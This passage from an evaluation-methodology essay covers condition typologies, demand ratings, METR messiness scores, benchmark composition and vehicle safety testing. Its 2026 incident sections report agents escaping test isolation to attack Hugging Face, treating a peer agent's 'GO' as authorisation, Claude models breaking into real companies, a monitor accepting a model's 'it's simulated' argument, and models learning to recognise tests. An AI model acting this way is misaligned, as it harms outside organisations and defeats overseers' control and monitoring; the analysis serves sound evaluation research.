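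Suppose the typology has three dimensions (deadline, objectives and approval), and all approvals are fast at the first site and slow at the second. Of the eight pairs of levels that occur at the second site, four include slow approval and so never occurred at the first. The measure is therefore 4/8, or 50 per cent. Without the approval dimension it would be zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the first site's tests had covered all the second site's conditions.

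The measure also gives a pair that occurs once in a thousand claims the same weight as one that occurs in half of them. It is not a forecast of failures, because the assistant might handle the new pairs well or badly. To test whether it predicts transfer better than a simple average, a researcher would have to relate it to the change in failure rate across several pairs of settings, then predict the change for a pair of settings left out of the calculation.

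### New tasks under familiar conditions

Reweighting applies a result to a new mix of the same task. A tester may also want to know how a tight deadline affects a task that nobody has tested under one. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational tests, deals with this by splitting the variance of the results into parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between conditions + task-by-condition variance

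The last part is large when a condition affects some tasks much more than others. Chance differences between runs add another part, which the tester can separate from the others only by repeating the same task under the same condition.

In this constructed example, two assistants have the same average failure rates under each condition:

| | Assistant A, slack | Assistant A, tight | Assistant B, slack | Assistant B, tight |
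|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Exchanges | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cancellations | 15% | 25% | 15% | 45% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

For assistant A, the variance between tasks is 16.7 (in squared percentage points), the variance between conditions is 25, and the task-by-condition variance is zero. A tester who measures a fourth task's failure rate with a slack deadline can add ten points to predict its rate with a tight one. For assistant B, the same three variances are 116.7, 25 and 50. The tight deadline again adds ten points on average, but it adds either nothing or 30 points on each task, so adding ten would have given the wrong prediction for all three tasks.

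Testing more tasks does not solve this problem. The effects on assistant B's tasks have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If that is also the spread among all similar tasks, the typical error in predicting the effect on one new task, after testing k tasks, is

14 × √(1 + 1/k)

The typical error in predicting the effect on a new task is 16 points after three tasks and still 14 after a hundred. The estimate of the average effect becomes very precise, but the effect on a single new task can still be far from that average. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks produced 85 per cent of the shortcuts, so the average effect of a blocked path is probably a poor guide to an eighth task.

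Describing the tasks better can help. If cancellations take more steps than refunds, the same time limit is tighter for cancellations, and measuring the limit per step might remove most of the task-by-condition variance. The typology then has to describe what a task demands as well as the circumstances in which the agent does it.

### Ratings of what a task demands

The largest test of this idea is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Most of the scales concern abilities, such as logical reasoning, or knowledge of a field. Two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. On a sample of the questions,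 GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

The ratings help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 59.1 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA and 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. All three supposedly test reasoning, but according to the ratings, OlymMATH demands much more of it than GSM8K, and GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

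For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared the statistical models with two predictors that use the question's text, one a fine-tuned language model and the other based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings).

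They scored each predictor by AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the language model answered correctly than to one that it answered wrongly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, gives these averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

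| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratings therefore predicted withheld results better than a simple average did. An average is easy to beat, because it gives every question the same chance of success and so cannot rank them. The fine-tuned language model is a stronger baseline, and the ratings beat it by only 0.022 on withheld tasks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this lead marginal. The ratings also did better than two existing taxonomies, one based on subject areas and the other on levels of learning.

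The shop's manager cares more about calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual success rates. On withheld benchmarks, the ratings were better calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

On withheld benchmarks, prediction got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on withheld benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prediction is probably weaker on unfamiliar material because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands untested and few questions are hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect better coverage of the combinations to restore most of the lost accuracy, but they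 have not shown this.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. The AUROC figures are a different measure and do not give the percentage of correct predictions. The accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71 per cent accurate for that model.

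ADeLe is better evidence for the general idea of a typology than for any typology of conditions. None of its scales covers deadlines, authority or conflicting objectives, and few of its questions involve an agent that has to act. It predicts whether an answer will be correct, which depends mainly on capability. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for propensities.

### METR's messiness ratings

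METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has used a list that is closer to a typology of conditions. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers also gave each task one point for each of 16 "messiness" factors present. They expected these factors, which include limited resources, novel situations and real-time coordination, to make real work harder than benchmark tasks.

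Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional point on the messiness score lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251). This result describes how well a line fits the rated tasks, so it does not establish that the messiness score predicts success on withheld tasks better than a simple average does.

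The score also weights all factors equally, so coordination in real time counts as much as a limited budget. Testers cannot extend the line to much messier work, because the tasks averaged 3.2 points and none had more than 8. For a workplace task with 12 points, the line predicts a success rate 71 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length (8.8 extra points × 8.1 percentage points each). If an agent succeeds on 60 per cent of the average tasks, the predicted rate is minus 11 per cent, which is impossible.

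METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, reports that time horizons have grown at similar rates in different domains but differ widely in absolute length. Even within METR's own tasks, which mostly involve software, a task's length only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR (2026), which announces an enlarged set of tasks, stresses the importance of defining which distribution of tasks METR wants to measure.

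METR also found that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole rather than with an automatic check. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Whitfill and others that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Reweighting cannot correct for this difference, because the definition of success has changed. A shop has the same problem if the test counts correct payments but the owner wants customers who do not complain.

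### From 95 to 34 per cent in a medical study

Bean and colleagues' medical experiment with 1,298 participants shows how large the gap between a test and real use can be. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed it in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. When language models received a doctor's complete description of a case, they identified the condition 95 per cent of the time. When people without the full medical picture consulted the same models in conversation, the figure was 34 per cent.

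To explain the difference, Raman and colleagues changed the test in steps:

| Test | Correct condition | Drop from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote the queries, one message each | 95% | |
| Patients wrote the queries, one message each | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients held a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients gave the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 points |

They attribute the first two drops to the test conditions, which a better benchmark could reproduce. They argue that the last drop depends on what people do with the advice, so measuring it requires an experiment with people. Taking the first two steps in the other order might change the size of each drop, but not their total of 31 points. The last drop, 30 points, is what remained after the first two, so it would include the effect of any other difference between the tests.

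This analysis explains a known result rather than predicting a withheld one, so it cannot show that a typology would have done better than a simple average. The benchmark average missed by 61 points. A typology with levels for who writes the query and how many messages follow could not have corrected that error by reweighting, because every run used a doctor's query and a single message, which left no data for the relevant combinations of levels.

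The study also covered what the patient should do next, such as stay at home or go to hospital. On this question the models were right 56 per cent of the time alone and 44 per cent with users. The same change in conditions thus lowered accuracy by 12 points here and 61 on the other question. A tester who used the drop on one question to predict the drop on the other would have been badly wrong, as with assistant B.

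Raman and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers publish their assumptions on a standard card, so that anyone planning to use a model can check them against their own setting. On the card they filled in for this study, four of the five assumptions do not hold in use and the fifth holds only partly. Users could not have forecast the model's performance from this card, but they would have seen reason not to rely on the 95 per cent figure.

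### Two sound results that do not join

An evaluator who lacks tests for the whole path from a benchmark to its consequences may try to combine separate studies. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. For the chain to hold, the result of one study must be the starting point of the next. Reynolds compares the two by the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

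His main example is legal research. Suppose that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from an application that finds its own texts. The application's final memos could still be unreliable, because neither study measured how often it overlooks important cases. If it overlooks one in 20 per cent of its searches, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the final memos are defective.

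These numbers are made up, but the problem occurs in practice. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and others of commercial legal-research tools. Vendors had advertised the tools as free of invented content because they search trusted databases, but tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each invented content on more than 17 per cent of queries.

A chain can also break when both studies use the same systems, cases and definitions. Reynolds describes reviewers who catch 90 per cent of defects on average, but not equally well for every system. For example, suppose two systems each write 100 drafts:

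| | Defective drafts | Caught by reviewers | Predicted to remain (10% of defects) | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with the higher benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| System with the lower benchmark score | 40 | 39 | 4 | 1 |

The reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90 per cent. But the better system mostly omits cases, which are hard to notice, while the weaker one invents citations, which are easy to check. After review, the better system is actually four times as risky as the weaker one, but applying the average catch rate to both makes it look four times as safe. The correct calculation uses each system's own catch rate.

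Reynolds then describes a fictional law firm in Ontario that wants to use such an application for memos about termination clauses and memos about notice periods. The firm tests each use on 200 past cases, once with ordinary search results and once with similar but irrelevant cases added. It decides in advance to accept a use only if the defect rate after review is below 3 per cent and no citations are untraceable. In the invented results for ordinary searches, one of the 200 termination memos is still defective after review. The firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2.35 per cent, so this use passes. The notice period memos fail, with 18 of 200 defective. With irrelevant cases added, two termination memos are defective and the upper limit rises to 3.11 per cent, just above the threshold, so there is not enough evidence to pass or fail that use.

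The firm has in effect tested four cells of a small typology. Pooling the two kinds of request would have given 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75 per cent, a rate that describes neither kind. The study does not confirm that the model's benchmark score predicts performance at the firm, because it covers only one application and so has only one score to compare with the results. The firm's decision rests on its own results instead of the benchmark. To show that the score predicts defects, the firm would have to test the same requests on several applications with different benchmark scores.

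Reynolds grants that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate his principle, and he contributes a procedure for applying it. His examples show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. In practice, two studies in the same cell of a typology may still involve different systems, outcomes or periods.

Publishing only an average can also prevent others from applying the results to their own setting later. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and others that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in score was only 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average change per question, ignoring direction, was 6.8 points. Some of the larger figure may be chance variation between runs, which doesn't cancel out when direction is ignored. Even so, someone whose cases resemble the questions on which scores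 fell needs separate results for those questions. Similarly, the second shop can reweight the first shop's results only if the first tester published them by cell.

### Predicting a withheld task or site

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's measurements, accepts any method of estimating an agent's success rates as long as researchers evaluate it on held-out data. A typology should pass the same test. Before seeing results from a new site or family of tasks, the tester uses the typology to predict the system's failure rate there, then runs the system and compares the result with the prediction.

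The tester has to withhold the whole site or family. Claims from the same shop resemble each other, so predicting results on a random tenth of them is much easier than predicting results on another shop's claims. In the ADeLe study, accuracy fell when Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks, and fell further when they withheld whole benchmarks. The tester must also fix the dimensions, level definitions and combination rule in advance. Otherwise the tester could add an approval dimension after seeing the second shop's failures and then claim to have predicted them.

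The prediction needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as the average rate at the sites already tested. At the second shop, the average from the first shop predicts 1.8 per cent, reweighting predicts 5.7, and the true rate is 9.7. The average is off by 7.9 points and reweighting by 4.0, so the typology improves the prediction but still leaves a large error. Results recorded by cell show where that error comes from. Three cells match the prediction, but the fourth, late and rushed claims, has twice the expected rate, which suggests that something about those claims differs between the shops.

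A win at one site is weak evidence, because a useless typology would beat the average about half the time. Its chance of winning at five independent sites in a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The difference in error matters too, because a typology that beats the average every time by only a tenth of a point is not worth the work of classifying claims.

The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* could already be used to test whether results carry over to new tasks. A researcher could fit a model to six of them, predict the result on the seventh, and repeat this until each task has been left out once. Each variant of each task has 30 runs. If the true shortcut rate were 17.6 per cent and the runs were independent, the measured rate would have a standard error of 7 percentage points, so even a correct prediction of the true rate would often miss the measured rate by that much. An eighth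 task that nobody has run yet would be a stricter test, because the results for the first seven are public.

Faulty scoring at the withheld site can make a good typology seem to predict poorly. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the benchmark understate by nearly 50 per cent how often leading agents succeed in five out of five attempts. The tester should read a sample of the failures before concluding that a prediction was wrong.

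A successful prediction also applies only to a limited range of settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration of users, tasks, organisation and AI system. If the shop replaces the model behind its assistant, the counts of claims in each cell may still be useful, but the failure rates apply only to the old model. The tester has to run the cells again with the new model and make a new prediction for a site it has not yet served.

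## Which conditions does a typology miss?

Testers can sample only the conditions that someone has listed. Engineers who test automated vehicles have dealt with this problem longer than AI evaluators have. Their typologies are the most developed, and public crash investigations let outsiders check what those typologies leave out.

### How engineers describe driving conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as certain streets in daylight without snow. Outside this domain, the system must hand control to a person or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that the domain is also part of any safety claim. A good record on dry city streets is therefore little evidence of safety on icy ones. A shop could similarly limit its refund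 assistant to, for example, claims in English for less than $200, and send everything else to an employee.

Within the domain, engineers often sort conditions into layers. A common model has six: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as messages from traffic lights. A driving scenario then adds the order of events, which the cells of a typology leave out. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, take a scenario from words to numbers in three steps:

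- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in on a motorway".
- A logical scenario gives each variable a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 40 km/h.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 18 metres and a difference of 20 km/h, which leaves 3.2 seconds before a collision if neither car changes speed.

The refund assistant's tight deadline can be specified in the same steps, first in words, then as a range of tightness, and finally as a fixed limit on tool calls.

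The international standard ISO 34503 provides a way to describe operational design domains, and ISO 34502 provides a process for evaluating safety with scenarios. Both are voluntary, but the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to define the domain and demonstrate safety in scenarios relevant to it.

### Finding rare crashes

Average US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Showing that an automated vehicle is as safe as a human driver can therefore take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary traffic. To shorten the test, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the vehicle to make dangerous moves at selected moments and drive normally the rest of the time.

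This makes crashes far more common than in real traffic, so each crash has to count for less. The method is called importance sampling, and the weight of a crash is

weight = probability of the events in natural traffic / probability of the events in the test

If a dangerous cut-in has a chance of 1 in 10,000 in natural traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as 0.001 crashes.

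In a simulation of a two-lane motorway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32 per cent of the adversarial tests, compared with 0.000016 per cent of the tests in natural traffic. On average, an adversarial crash was therefore weighted as about one twenty-thousandth of a natural one. The weighted results agreed with those from natural traffic, and reaching the same precision required about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across their experiments.

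Training the surrounding cars was difficult because most of the data contained almost nothing dangerous. Feng and colleagues solved this by discarding the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of the steps in one experiment. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later used the same learning method to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) guides the learning with a continuous measure of risk, because crashes alone give too sparse a signal.

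Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as tests in their model of natural traffic. An event with zero probability in that model also has zero weight, so it won't count toward the estimated crash rate no matter how much accelerated testing is done.

### Unknown hazards and the Cruise collision

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part of a vehicle works as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can fix or avoid the known hazardous scenarios. They have to search for unknown ones and then argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably small.

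A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how hard this search can be. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response, and dragged her underneath it for about six metres. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

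Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, 5 million miles of driving would have a 5 to 39 per cent chance of including one. Accelerated testing would help only if the traffic model allowed one car to throw a person in front of another and the test continued after the impact. Feng and colleagues compared crash rates, crash types, impact speeds and near misses in their simulations, but not what the vehicle did after a crash.

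The six layers include pedestrians and other cars, so the typology had a place for everyone involved. The sequence of events was harder to cover. With 20 kinds of event, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences of four, and few teams would write this one down. But the tester didn't need the whole sequence, because a test could start with a dummy under a stationary vehicle and check whether the vehicle moves. This test is much easier to think of after the accident, but it follows a general rule of testing the safe response itself under bad conditions.

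### Two incidents of 2026

AI evaluators encountered cases of their own in 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated found each other through a shared service for installing software. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

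Blocked paths played a large part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Agents with hard tasks may also have worked longer and so had more time to find the board. METR found that many of the agents had an impossible task, because the given flaw could not be used to break in. Nobody had intended these tasks to be impossible. OpenAI traces the earliest related behaviour to a training run in May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach.

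The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Some continued the attack days after they had the right answer. In another case, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

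Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for flags. The incidents began with a mistake in the test set-up. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look. In two of the tests, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company instead.

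In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised this view after a longer analysis, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. Researchers restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, but attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

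An open connection that nobody knew about is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

The table compares the main features of these incidents with the typologies and experiments described earlier.

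| Feature | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | On an existing list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permitted way to finish | Most tasks discussed had never been solved | Fictional target hard to reach in some runs | In recent experiments, but not as a dimension of the older typologies |
| Contradictory information | Published scoring rules differed from the ones in use | Instructions denied internet access that existed | Yes (Barres and colleagues) |
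| Unclear limits | – | No stated limit on where to look | Yes (goal clarity in Kim and Soergel, vague policy in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) |
| Deadline | Another agent set one | – | Yes, on several lists |
| Authority | An agent accepted permission from a peer | Opus 4.7 assumed that it could attack a real company | Yes (Barres and colleagues) |
| Contact between separate test runs | Through a shared service | None | No |
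| Beliefs about the scorer | Agents expected a check that did not exist | – | No |
| Signs that a system is real | Some agents recognised an outside company | Mixed | No, though evaluation awareness is related |

The three features missing from every list concern the boundary between a test and the outside world. Researchers describing human work had no reason to include them.

This comparison relies on hindsight. Nobody used these lists to predict the attack, and one of the investigators titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me". Broad labels such as "authority" fit almost any incident, and many harmless cybersecurity tests also have unclear limits or unsolvable tasks.

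### Conditions nobody listed

Anthropic reports that its tests lacked one condition, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. In a typology, this condition is a pair of levels, and any covering array would have included it if both levels had been on Anthropic's list. But someone would first have had to think of "signs that the system is real" as a dimension.

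The best reply to this objection is that an incomplete list can still be safe to use if it also limits where the system operates, which is the purpose of an operational design domain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that they do not support broad claims about how an agent will behave, though narrower claims about a bounded mission may be possible once better methods are available.

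The reply works only if someone notices when the system leaves its domain. The refund assistant's software can check whether a claim exceeds $200, but it has no check for a condition nobody thought of. Anthropic's tests depended on the condition "no internet access", which was on the list and in the instructions, but nobody confirmed it was true. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every connection before the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Testers should therefore check the limits of the domain by technical means rather than rely on the prompt.

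### Conditions that agents create

A tester sets the condition at the start of a run, but the agent can change it. If the refund assistant promises a customer the money by five o'clock, it has turned a slack deadline into a tight one. Richard and colleagues point out that agents also choose which sources to consult. If an agent consults different sources under a tight deadline, both its deadline and its information have changed, and the tester can't easily tell which affected the result.

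As with whole conversations, the tester can treat everything after the start as part of the outcome. If the tester assigns the starting levels at random, the difference in failure rates is still a valid estimate of their total effect. That effect includes the effects of any promises the assistant makes and any sources it chooses.

The tester can then look for possible causes in the logs. Suppose the assistant makes a promise in 30 of 100 runs with a slack deadline, and fails in 6 of those 30 but in 1 of the other 70. The promises may have caused the failures, or the assistant may make promises mainly to difficult customers, with whom it would fail more often anyway. To find out which, the tester can take conversations up to the same point, add a promise to a random half of them, and let the assistant continue all of them. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method when they edited the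 evidence in earlier runs.

This solution assumes that runs do not affect each other. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent in one run could change the conditions in hundreds of others, so the 700 attacking agents are closer to one observation of a large group than to 700 independent observations. A tester who cannot fully separate the runs should treat all runs that share a service as a single unit. Runs can also affect each other when an agent remembers earlier sessions.

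### Conditions too rare to sample

In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. Even if the runs were independent, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including a break-in. Yet when Anthropic simulated those circumstances, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs.

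The failure was therefore rare mainly because the circumstances were rare. A tester who knows about these circumstances can create them on purpose, as with any rare cell, and see the problem in only a few runs. Weighting the results afterwards is harder than in the driving tests, because AI evaluators seldom have records like the engineers' traffic data.

Anthropic is cautious about how far its 80 per cent figure applies to real systems, because the replication really was a simulation. Some failures may also be rare even within their cell, for example because they depend on an unusual choice early in the run. To find those, even in the right circumstances, the tester needs either many more runs or a search that steers towards failures.

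### Conditions that change after the test

A test result can become outdated even if nobody replaces the model. Richard and colleagues list changes in prompts, tools, runtime policies and stored memory as reasons an agent's behaviour may change. If the shop lets its assistant issue store credit, a failed payment becomes a different test condition, because the assistant can now work around it.

The software around a model can greatly change a test's result. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A rate measured without these protections is useful for judging the model itself, and could be relevant if a customer used the model without them, but it could greatly overstate the risk in ChatGPT.

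Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The shop could rerun its main cells every three months and whenever someone changes the assistant's prompt, tools or permissions. This limits how outdated the results can be, although conditions may still change between tests.

Developers can also train models for conditions once they know that evaluators test them. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within its scope to its pre-release tests. When Anthropic replicated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, down from 80.

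Such training is desirable if it teaches the assistant the right behaviour, such as stopping when a payment fails. But the assistant may learn only to recognise the test. Testers can guard against this by publishing the dimensions and keeping some implementations private. If public and private scenarios were equally hard before training, and the assistant now fails in 2 per cent of the public ones and 9 per cent of the private ones, much of what it learned applies only to the public versions. Anthropic used a withheld test of biased reasoning, and its two newest models had the lowest rates of bias, which is some evidence that their improvement extends beyond familiar scenarios.

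### Automated audits

An automated audit searches for bad behaviour without a fixed list of conditions. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs such audits. The tester writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its user". An auditor model then invents a situation and simulates the users and tools, and it can go back and try another approach. Another model scores the transcripts.

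In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to be responding more to a familiar kind of story than to actual harm. Few people would have included resemblance to a scandal among a typology's dimensions.

Because the auditor adapts to each model, each model gets a different test, which makes models harder to compare. Suppose the auditor finds failures in 12 of 100 conversations with model A and 6 of 100 with model B. Model B may be safer, or the auditor may have found a better way to attack A. The tester can rerun the same starting situations on both models, but situations discovered with A will tend to target A's weaknesses. Situations discovered with a third model would make the comparison fairer.

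Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is closer to a conventional measurement. The tester specifies one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios meant to elicit it, then reports how often it appears. This makes models easier to compare on that behaviour, but the tester has to know what to look for.

Audits can miss serious problems too. According to Anthropic, its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents. An auditor that invents its situations in text may never produce one where the instructions say there is no connection but there really is.

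### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers whatever conditions occur in actual use, including those nobody listed. It can also cover the tests themselves. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations and training. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them (1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

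Monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that monitoring was not running on those evaluations. An internal team had already noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, so detecting a new condition is of little use if nobody acts on it.

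Monitoring data are also hard to compare between systems. Lin and colleagues describe this problem in California's disengagement reports, which recorded how often companies' automated driving systems disengaged during road tests. Companies chose different routes and reported in different ways, so a low rate could mean a good system or easy roads. National crash reports don't include mileage, and several reports may describe the same crash. Kusano and others avoided the mileage problem by comparing 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo with human driving, but their comparison still depends on matching the places and conditions.

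Two shops' counts of wrong refunds have the same problem. To compare the shops' assistants, a tester would have to turn the recorded failures into scenarios with fixed values and run both assistants on them. The comparison would then be fair, but only for conditions that a customer has already encountered.
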